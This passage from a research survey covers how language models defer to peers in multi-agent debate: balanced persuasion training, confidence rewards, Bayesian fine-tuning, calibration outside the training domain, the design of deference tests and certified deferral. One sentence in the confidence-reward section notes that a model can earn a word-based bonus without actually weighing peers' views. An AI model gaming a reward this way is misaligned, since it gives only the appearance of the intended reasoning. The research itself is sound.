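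A test with only wrong peers would have favored training on resistance alone over balanced training, which was the better method. When an opponent argued repeatedly for false answers, the 70B model accepted them 60.8% of the time without either kind of training, 22.7% after balanced training, and 15.1% after training on resistance alone.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model. Both answered alone before the discussion, so the model that went first was the first to read its partner's answer and be influenced by it. Without training, the team's accuracy on trivia was 8.7 points lower when the 70B model went first. Balanced training of the 70B model greatly reduced this difference and raised the team's average over both orders from 71.7% to 74.2%. The 70B model scored 73.1% alone in another trivia test, so the main benefit was probably that the weaker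 model no longer lowered the stronger one's accuracy.

The improvement carried over to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning. The gap between the two speaking orders shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8, and average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.1%. However, the partner was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that had generated the training conversations, so the result does not show how the trained model would treat an unfamiliar partner.

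Balanced training seems to have taught models to judge a peer's answer rather than its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the peer's were alone enough to predict 95.9% of its decisions to switch or stay. How confident the peer sounded had no significant effect. Heeding confidence would have helped little in the training conversations, because models were instructed to argue for their answers whether or not those answers were right.

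### Rewards for stating and using confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes training that targets confidence directly. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which stated their confidence from 0 to 10. They first learned from examples in which the confidence figure came from agreement among sampled answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a higher reward more likely. Apart from scaling, the reward for confidence was:

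confidence reward = z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the stated confidence, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it states 60% and −0.98 if it states 90%.

On difficult questions, this training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama. Expected calibration error fell from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen and from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama, while accuracy hardly changed.

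A second stage trained the models to answer after reading their peers' answers, reasoning and confidence:

total reward = λ₁ z + λ₂ × confidence reward

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between accuracy and calibration. The formula doesn't directly reward a model for considering a peer's confidence, so a model learns to do so only if it leads to more correct answers. During training, the models stopped responding to their peers and gave only a final answer. To counter this, the researchers added a bonus for words such as "convinced" and "skeptical", but a model can write these words without weighing what its peers said.

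The table compares the trained debate with ordinary debate and with a plain vote, using five copies of each model.

| Benchmark | Qwen, vote | Qwen, ordinary debate | Qwen, trained debate | Llama, vote | Llama, ordinary debate | Llama, trained debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
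| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

Trained debate beat the vote in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The skill also carried over to new questions. The average gain over the vote was about 4 points on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which the training questions did not include, and 0.8 points on the other four benchmarks.

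Confidence accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers also trained a version to pick the best answer without the confidence reward. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the one with the confidence reward was more accurate by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Each debate was between copies of the same model, which had learned to use the confidence scale in the same way. An 8 out of 10 from another developer's model might indicate a different level of confidence.

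### When confidence pushes a debate upward

The same paper offers a proof that debate improves beliefs on average if confidence is higher for right answers. It extends the counting model of Choi and colleagues, in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged. A debater now adds each peer's confidence to the count for that peer's answer, instead of adding one. If α is the debater's count for the right answer and A is its total count, then:

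new belief = (α + confidence placed on the right answer) / (A + total confidence)

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the share of the stated confidence that went to the right answer. If that share is on average larger than the old belief, the belief tends to rise, a process called a submartingale.

Suppose a debater starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It reads one message from an identical copy, which is also right 60% of the time.

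| Copy's message | Debater's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|
| Right answer, confidence 0.9 | 66.1% |
| Right answer, confidence 0.3 | 62.3% |
| Wrong answer, confidence 0.3 | 56.6% |
| Wrong answer, confidence 0.9 | 50.8% |

If the copy states 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.3 whenever it is wrong, the average new belief is 0.6 × 66.1% + 0.4 × 56.6% = 62.3%. If it picks 0.9 or 0.3 by tossing a coin, the average is exactly 60%, with no upward drift. If it states 0.9 when wrong and 0.3 when right, the average falls to 57.7%.

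The proof requires confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. Confidence that depends only on the question's difficulty produces no drift, even if its AUROC is good. The AUROC figures for the trained models compare answers to different questions, so they do not show that the models meet this condition.

The proof also has a small gap, because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. Suppose the copy always states 0.5 when it is wrong, and states 0.05 or 1 equally often when it is right. Its average confidence is then higher when it is right, but the debater's average belief falls slightly, to 59.9%. Requiring right answers to have higher confidence across the whole range, not just on average, closes the gap.

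### Practice with scripted peers and with a model's own solutions

Song and colleagues trained their five models on quiz contests with scripted peers. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated prepared responses that ended in the right answer. They trained others by reinforcement learning, and the most accurate of these could reason freely and earned a reward only for a right final answer.

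Supervised fine-tuning raised receptivity by 6.6 percentage points but lowered resistance by 16.3. The models improved most when their peers were right. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's receptivity rose from 44.1% to 94.5%. When the peers gave the most plausible wrong answer, the trained models could do worse than the untrained ones. Models that had learned to copy their peers would show this pattern.

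Reinforcement learning improved receptivity and kept resistance within a point of its original level. The most accurate version averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, a relative loss of 7.5%. The untrained models had lost 7.7%, so training made the models better at answering questions but barely reduced the share of accuracy they lost with peers. Song and colleagues call this a loss of robustness in their abstract but report no real change in their results. The gain in accuracy carried over to new sets of questions, but the same script generated the peers in training and testing.

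*Learning from Self-Debate*, posted in January 2026, uses a model's own solutions in place of scripted peers. The model writes eight solutions to a math problem. In the version that worked best overall, a program picks one solution for each of the two most common answers and shows both to the model in random order. The model answers again, and training rewards right answers on both attempts. The solutions come with no stated confidence, so the model has to judge the arguments.

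The table shows average accuracy on four sets of math problems when five copies of a model debate for one round. The comparison models had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training problems, without the second attempt.

| Model | Ordinary training, vote | Ordinary training, debate | Self-debate training, vote | Self-debate training, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
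| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Self-debate training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after debate by 8.0 points. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points, and the debate itself accounts for the other 5.5. Some of the improvement may be due to extra training, because the second attempts added as many as eight more responses per problem.

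The benefit carried over to debates where each copy read only some of its peers' responses, and to debates where a central copy combined the responses. These tests still used mathematics and copies of the same model, so they do not show whether the model could judge a different model's reasoning. On three of the four sets, accuracy peaked in the early rounds of debate and then fell. The paper's version of the counting model predicts this, because each new critique changes the growing counts less while the copies' answers become more alike.

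### Training on the right update

These methods reward a model based on whether answers are right. This is a noisy way to teach a model how much to update, because a sound update can still lead to a wrong answer. A model could instead learn from the choices an ideal Bayesian would make with the same evidence.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task with five rounds. In each round, the model recommended one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences, then saw the user's actual choice. One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned from an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, and another from the users' true choices. The Bayesian-trained version matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version and about a third for the model without either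 kind of training. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the ideal, at 0.61 instead of 0.30.

The researchers then used probes to read each model's estimate of the user's preferences from its internal activity, and calculated the best flight from that estimate. This raised agreement with the ideal from 69% to 78% for the model trained on true choices, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained one. The model trained on true choices therefore contained information about the user's preferences that it did not fully use when choosing flights.

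This kind of training could teach a model to apply the log-odds rule to its peers directly. In the treaty example, if both models were calibrated and their errors were independent, the target would be 79% for B even if A later proved correct. But Tsvilodub and colleagues studied user preferences, not peers, and they leave other tasks to future work. To build training examples for peers, researchers would need to know how accurate each peer is and how much its errors overlap with the model's.

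### Confidence outside the training domain

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) casts doubt on whether a model that learns to state honest confidence will also recognize its mistakes on subjects its training did not cover. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, and used a probe to read each prediction as a number. On topics held out from training, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with the models' true accuracy, so the training worked.

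On questions unlike the training data, however, the predictions mainly tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favors one option over the others. After Qwen3.5-9B trained on arithmetic, its predictions on similar arithmetic correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. After it trained on medicine, its predictions on other medical topics correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine.

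Consistency is often a good guide to accuracy, because a capable model's consistent answers are usually right. It fails when the model keeps choosing the same wrong option. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, it has a 1% chance of answering correctly, but its consistency is 0.88 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. Predicting its accuracy from its consistency would give a figure far too high. The experiment did not let models reason before answering, and a model that checks its work might catch more of these mistakes.

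*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also began its confidence training with figures based on agreement among samples. Its gains on new benchmarks may therefore come partly from using consistency as a sign of correctness, which would help on most questions but not on those the model consistently gets wrong.

Stated confidence can transfer especially badly to new subjects. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, compared ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. When the model was rewarded for stating accurate confidence, its expected calibration error was 0.189 on mathematics and 0.562 on the science questions in GPQA. All of the error on GPQA was overconfidence, which implies that the model's stated confidence averaged about 94% while it got 38% of the questions right.

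Wang and colleagues' method uses a probe to estimate, partway through the reasoning, how likely the model is to reach the right answer. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the probe's estimates at promising and unpromising points. The calibration error was 0.091 on mathematics and 0.102 on GPQA, so how much calibration worsens outside the training domain depends on the method. Most of the advantage on GPQA seems to come from using a probe, since a model trained only to give right answers had an error of 0.110 when its confidence was also measured with a probe. A peer normally receives the model's stated confidence, not the probe's estimate.

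### A peer that is consistently wrong

Suppose the peer in the treaty example has learned a wrong date and answers B almost every time. If its confidence follows its consistency, it will state about 90%. Asking again is unlikely to reveal the mistake, and a calibration map cannot separate it from the peer's well-founded answers at the same confidence. The first model needs evidence from outside the peer, such as the peer's record on treaty dates, the text of the treaties or an answer from a model that learned the dates from another source.

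Training the first model to judge its peer's answer may not help either. A persuasion-balanced model tends to switch when it finds the peer's answer more plausible than its own. It may readily accept the peer's wrong date if it has seen the same one, and may reject a correct date if only it has learned a wrong one.

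## How to test whether deference is sound

A model can yield to its peers less often without becoming better at judging them. A conformity rate covers only the cases where the peers are wrong, and final accuracy depends on how often they are wrong in a particular test. The most informative cases are disagreements in which exactly one side is right.

### The break-even point

Let s be the share of these disagreements in which the model is right. Then:

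accuracy = s × resistance + (1 − s) × receptivity

In the experiment by Hussain and Nielbo, a prompt to reflect raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3. If s is the share of disagreements in which the model is right, the prompt improves accuracy only when 7.9 × s is greater than 15.3 × (1 − s), so s must exceed 15.3/23.2, or about 66%. The prompt raises accuracy by 3.3 points if the model is right in 80% of the disagreements, but lowers it by 3.7 if the model is right in half of them. By the same calculation, question distillation breaks even at 53% and anchored reconsideration at 69%. All three would look like improvements if judged by conformity rates alone.

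The value of s depends on the two models' accuracy and on how much their errors overlap. In the earlier example of models with 80% and 70% accuracy, the stronger model is right in 63% of disagreements if their errors are independent and in 75% if they share more errors. If the measured rates carried over to that pair, the prompt would hurt the stronger model in the first case and help it in the second.

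A script can also determine s. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, the unanimous peers always contradicted the model, so s equaled the model's accuracy when working alone, roughly 75% on MMLU and 37% on GPQA. At those values of s, reflection gains about 2 points on MMLU and loses about 7 on GPQA.

The value of s can even change which of two models has the better policy for deferring. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) analyzed how models responded when a user suggested a right or wrong answer to a four-option question. GPT-4o-mini kept 96.1% of its correct answers and accepted 31.6% of corrections, while Claude 3.5 Haiku kept 52.4% and accepted 99.8%. Haiku's policy is better when s is below 61%, and GPT-4o-mini's is better above that.

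Using the answer key to choose test cases can make a remedy look much better than it is. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a prompt urging independence raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group that contained only initially correct answers, so every switch in that group was a mistake. When the researchers chose cases without the key, the prompt had no clear effect on accuracy.

### A combined test

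Researchers have run most parts of a better test, but in separate studies. The following combination is a proposal:

1. Each model answers every question alone, several times, and gives a probability for each option. The researchers record these answers before any model sees a peer's message.
2. The researchers select messages from real peers and attach each peer's measured accuracy on earlier questions.
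3. The model reads a message and gives new probabilities. In one control run it reconsiders without seeing a peer, and in another it reads unrelated text of the same length.
4. The researchers compare the final probabilities with those from the best rule they can fit on separate questions.

The run without peers is a reflection control. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) used this control with models that answer questions about images. It took the rate at which each model changed its answers with real peers and subtracted the rate without peers.

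The test should also include peers who say the model's estimate is too low and peers who say it is too high. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna revised their estimates in an audit task more when an external reviewer called the estimates too low than when the reviewer called them too high. If peers object in only one direction, a preference for cautious estimates could look like deference.

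A test of deference should vary stated confidence, track record, argument quality and overlap of errors independently. These often go together in real messages, since a strong peer tends to have both a better record and better arguments. Researchers could collect a large pool of messages and select from it so that, for example, weak arguments come with high confidence as often as with low. They could also make real peers less reliable without writing their answers for them. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), six models used as advisers became less accurate as the share of misleading information increased.

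When messages are selected this way, their stated confidence may no longer indicate which answers are right, which is also a drawback of scripted peers. The test therefore also needs a set of messages in which each kind is as common as it is in practice.

In groups, accuracy also depends on how many peers are right. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* varied this number among four peers. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% with none right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

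### Scoring the final probability

Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's confidence with that of a Bayesian who knew only the adviser's stated accuracy. A rule fitted to real disagreements could also account for shared errors and for each model's habits in stating confidence. A simple version is:

log-odds(final) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds(own) + b₂ × log-odds(peer)

Both probabilities refer to the same claim, and the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ can differ with the peer's track record and error overlap.

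The Brier score suits this comparison because it shows the cost of a bad update. If the best available probability for a claim is p and the model gives q, its expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can avoid the (q − p)² term but not the p(1 − p) term. In the treaty example, the best probability for A is 21%. A model that moves from 70% to 10% has an avoidable loss of 0.012, compared with 0.24 for one that stays at 70%. The smaller error would not show up in accuracy, because both 10% and 21% lead to answer B. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 430 similar disagreements. With two levels for each of the four features, there are 16 combinations, and testing each one with the same precision would take nearly 7,000 disagreements.

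The fitted rule uses only numbers, so a model can also beat it by finding a mistake in the peer's argument. Researchers should therefore run the test both with and without arguments. If the model beats the rule only when it can read the arguments, it is probably judging them well.

### Guarding against misleading results

Lucky guesses make a model look too easily swayed. Asking the model each question several times, without showing it the other model's answer, can identify these guesses. Unlike Hussain and Nielbo's check, this method doesn't favor questions on which the model is stubborn. If a question has four options and they are shuffled each time, a model that is purely guessing will be right three times in a row only 1.6% of the time.

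The order of the options can also distort a score. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score. Researchers should shuffle the order of the options and peers, and vary the wording. When Nee and colleagues phrased a correct suggestion in three ways, Gemma 3 4B made the same decision to switch or keep its answer all three times on only 7.8% of questions.

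Testing deference on new kinds of question requires a careful split between fitting and testing data. Nee and colleagues' 600 questions came from 272 basic questions, so a random split could put near-copies on both sides. When they estimated the models' reliability for a question, they left out every version of it. Weighting seven models by that reliability gave 96.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for a plain vote and 95.3% for the best single model.

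Researchers could also test deference to unseen peers by leaving out every model from one developer when fitting the rule, then using those models as peers. To test deference to peers that overstate their confidence, they could double the log-odds of the confidence stated in real messages and leave the answers unchanged. This turns 70% into 84% and 90% into 99%. A model that sees how often the peer is right at each inflated confidence level should discount those levels.

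### When another model grades the answers

Researchers commonly use another language model to judge open-ended answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tests whether peers' messages influence the judge as well as the answering model. Six models rated the same short answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the messages that the answering model had read.

On TruthfulQA, seeing the peers' messages led Mistral-7B, acting as judge, to give higher ratings when the peers were all right and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. So if the judge can see the debate, a lower score after contact with wrong peers may reflect the judge's reaction to the messages rather than a worse answer.

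A judge can still be unreliable when it cannot see the peers' messages. Across three benchmarks, four open judges gave an average score of 3.91 to known-correct answers and 2.32 to known-wrong ones. When they could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A test of deference should use an answer key where one exists. Otherwise, it should hide the peers' messages from the judges, check each judge on answers known to be correct or wrong, and report each judge's results separately.

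### What existing benchmarks cover

No published benchmark appears to combine all these parts. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) offers the closest test of decisions about a partner. In each of 324 scenarios, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The partners follow programmed rules, so Chu and Huang can calculate the best decision exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 58.3%.

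Their results also show why a test should score probabilities and decisions separately. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision between two versions of a partner's history whenever it should have, but it made the best decision in both versions only 86.1% of the time. For instance, it chose an unnecessarily protective contract even after the partner had succeeded. Supplying the exact probabilities did not reliably help. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones.

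| Part of the test | Already run by | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded before contact, real peers, reflection control | *Not All Flips Are Conformity* | Peers were copies of one model |
| Comparison with a Bayesian update | Kumaran and colleagues | Invented adviser |
| Peers' history, number and answers varied | Song and colleagues | Scripted peers; history showed agreement, not accuracy |
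| Resistance, receptivity and error overlap measured together | Nee and colleagues | Suggestions came from a user |
| Best decision calculated exactly | Chu and Huang | Simulated partners |
| All four message features varied independently, with real peers | Proposal | – |
| Final probability scored against a rule fitted to real disagreements | Proposal | – |

### Certified deferral

A related method, certified deferral, chooses how confident a model must be to answer without help, with a statistical limit on its error rate. Shen tested it with the stated confidence of 11 open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters:

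1. The model answers 200 questions with known answers and states its confidence in each.
2. For each possible threshold, the researcher counts the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
3. The Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for proportions, converts these counts into an upper limit on the true error rate. The more thresholds the researcher tries, the stricter the calculation becomes.
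4. The researcher picks the lowest threshold whose upper limit is acceptable. If there is none, the model passes on every question.

Suppose a threshold keeps 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong. If the researcher chose that threshold in advance, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is 16.4%, which meets a 20% target. If the researcher picked it from ten candidates, the upper limit is 20.2%, slightly above the target.

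Shen tested each model on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test met a 20% error target, and none met a 10% target. For all five models Shen checked, thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge led to error rates on TruthfulQA that were 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points above the 20% target.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to live debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. After each round, the system looks up past debates with similar levels of confidence and calculates a cautious estimate of accuracy. It acts on the answer if the estimate is high enough, and passes the question to a person if it is still too low after four rounds. On the benchmarks where the system acted, it took only 9% to 12% of the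 permitted number of wrong actions, so the estimates were very cautious.

### Passing questions to a fallible model

Shen designed the method for passing questions to people, and the guarantee covers only the answers that the model keeps. If another model receives the rest, its mistakes count too:

total error = share kept × error on kept answers + share passed on × recipient's error on those questions

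On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43.6% of the questions itself and deferred the rest. It got 14.2% of the questions it kept wrong. Its overall accuracy was 78.5%, so it would have been wrong on about 27% of the deferred questions. For the total error to stay within 20%, the model receiving those questions must get no more than 24.5% of them wrong. Its average accuracy doesn't show whether it can do this, because questions on which one model has low confidence may be hard for both.

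Passing doubtful questions to another model can lower accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), passing a small model's least confident 10% of answers to Gemma 4 31B lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9% in one setting and raised it from 79.6% to 80.0% in another. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), every amount of deferral tested made the results worse for one type of error.

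Shared errors also limit what a pair of models can achieve. The pair beats the recipient alone only if the first model keeps some cases that it gets right and the recipient would get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found few such cases. The models shared errors most often where the first was most confident. The first model did not defer on its confident mistakes, but the recipient would usually have made them too.

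A guarantee for two models has to cover the whole system. In *Conformal Cascade* (2026), each model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with probability 1 − α, and the system accepts an answer when it is the only one in the set. With K models, the guarantee can weaken to 1 − Kα, so three models with 95% guarantees may provide only 85% together. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) directly limits the expected rate of accepted errors for the whole chain. Its guarantee still requires new questions to resemble the ones used for calibration.

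Like a track record, the calibration data must match what the recipient will see, including whether it sees the first model's answer before giving its own.

Researchers could adapt the method to decide when a model should switch to a peer's answer, though this too is a proposal. They would take past disagreements in which exactly one side was right and the peer's confidence was above a threshold, then count how often the model was right. If the model was right in 40 of 100 and the threshold was chosen in advance, the upper limit on its rate of being right is 48.7%. This is below 50%, so the data would support switching. If the researchers had picked the threshold from ten candidates, the upper limit would be about 53%, and they would need more disagreements to justify the switch.
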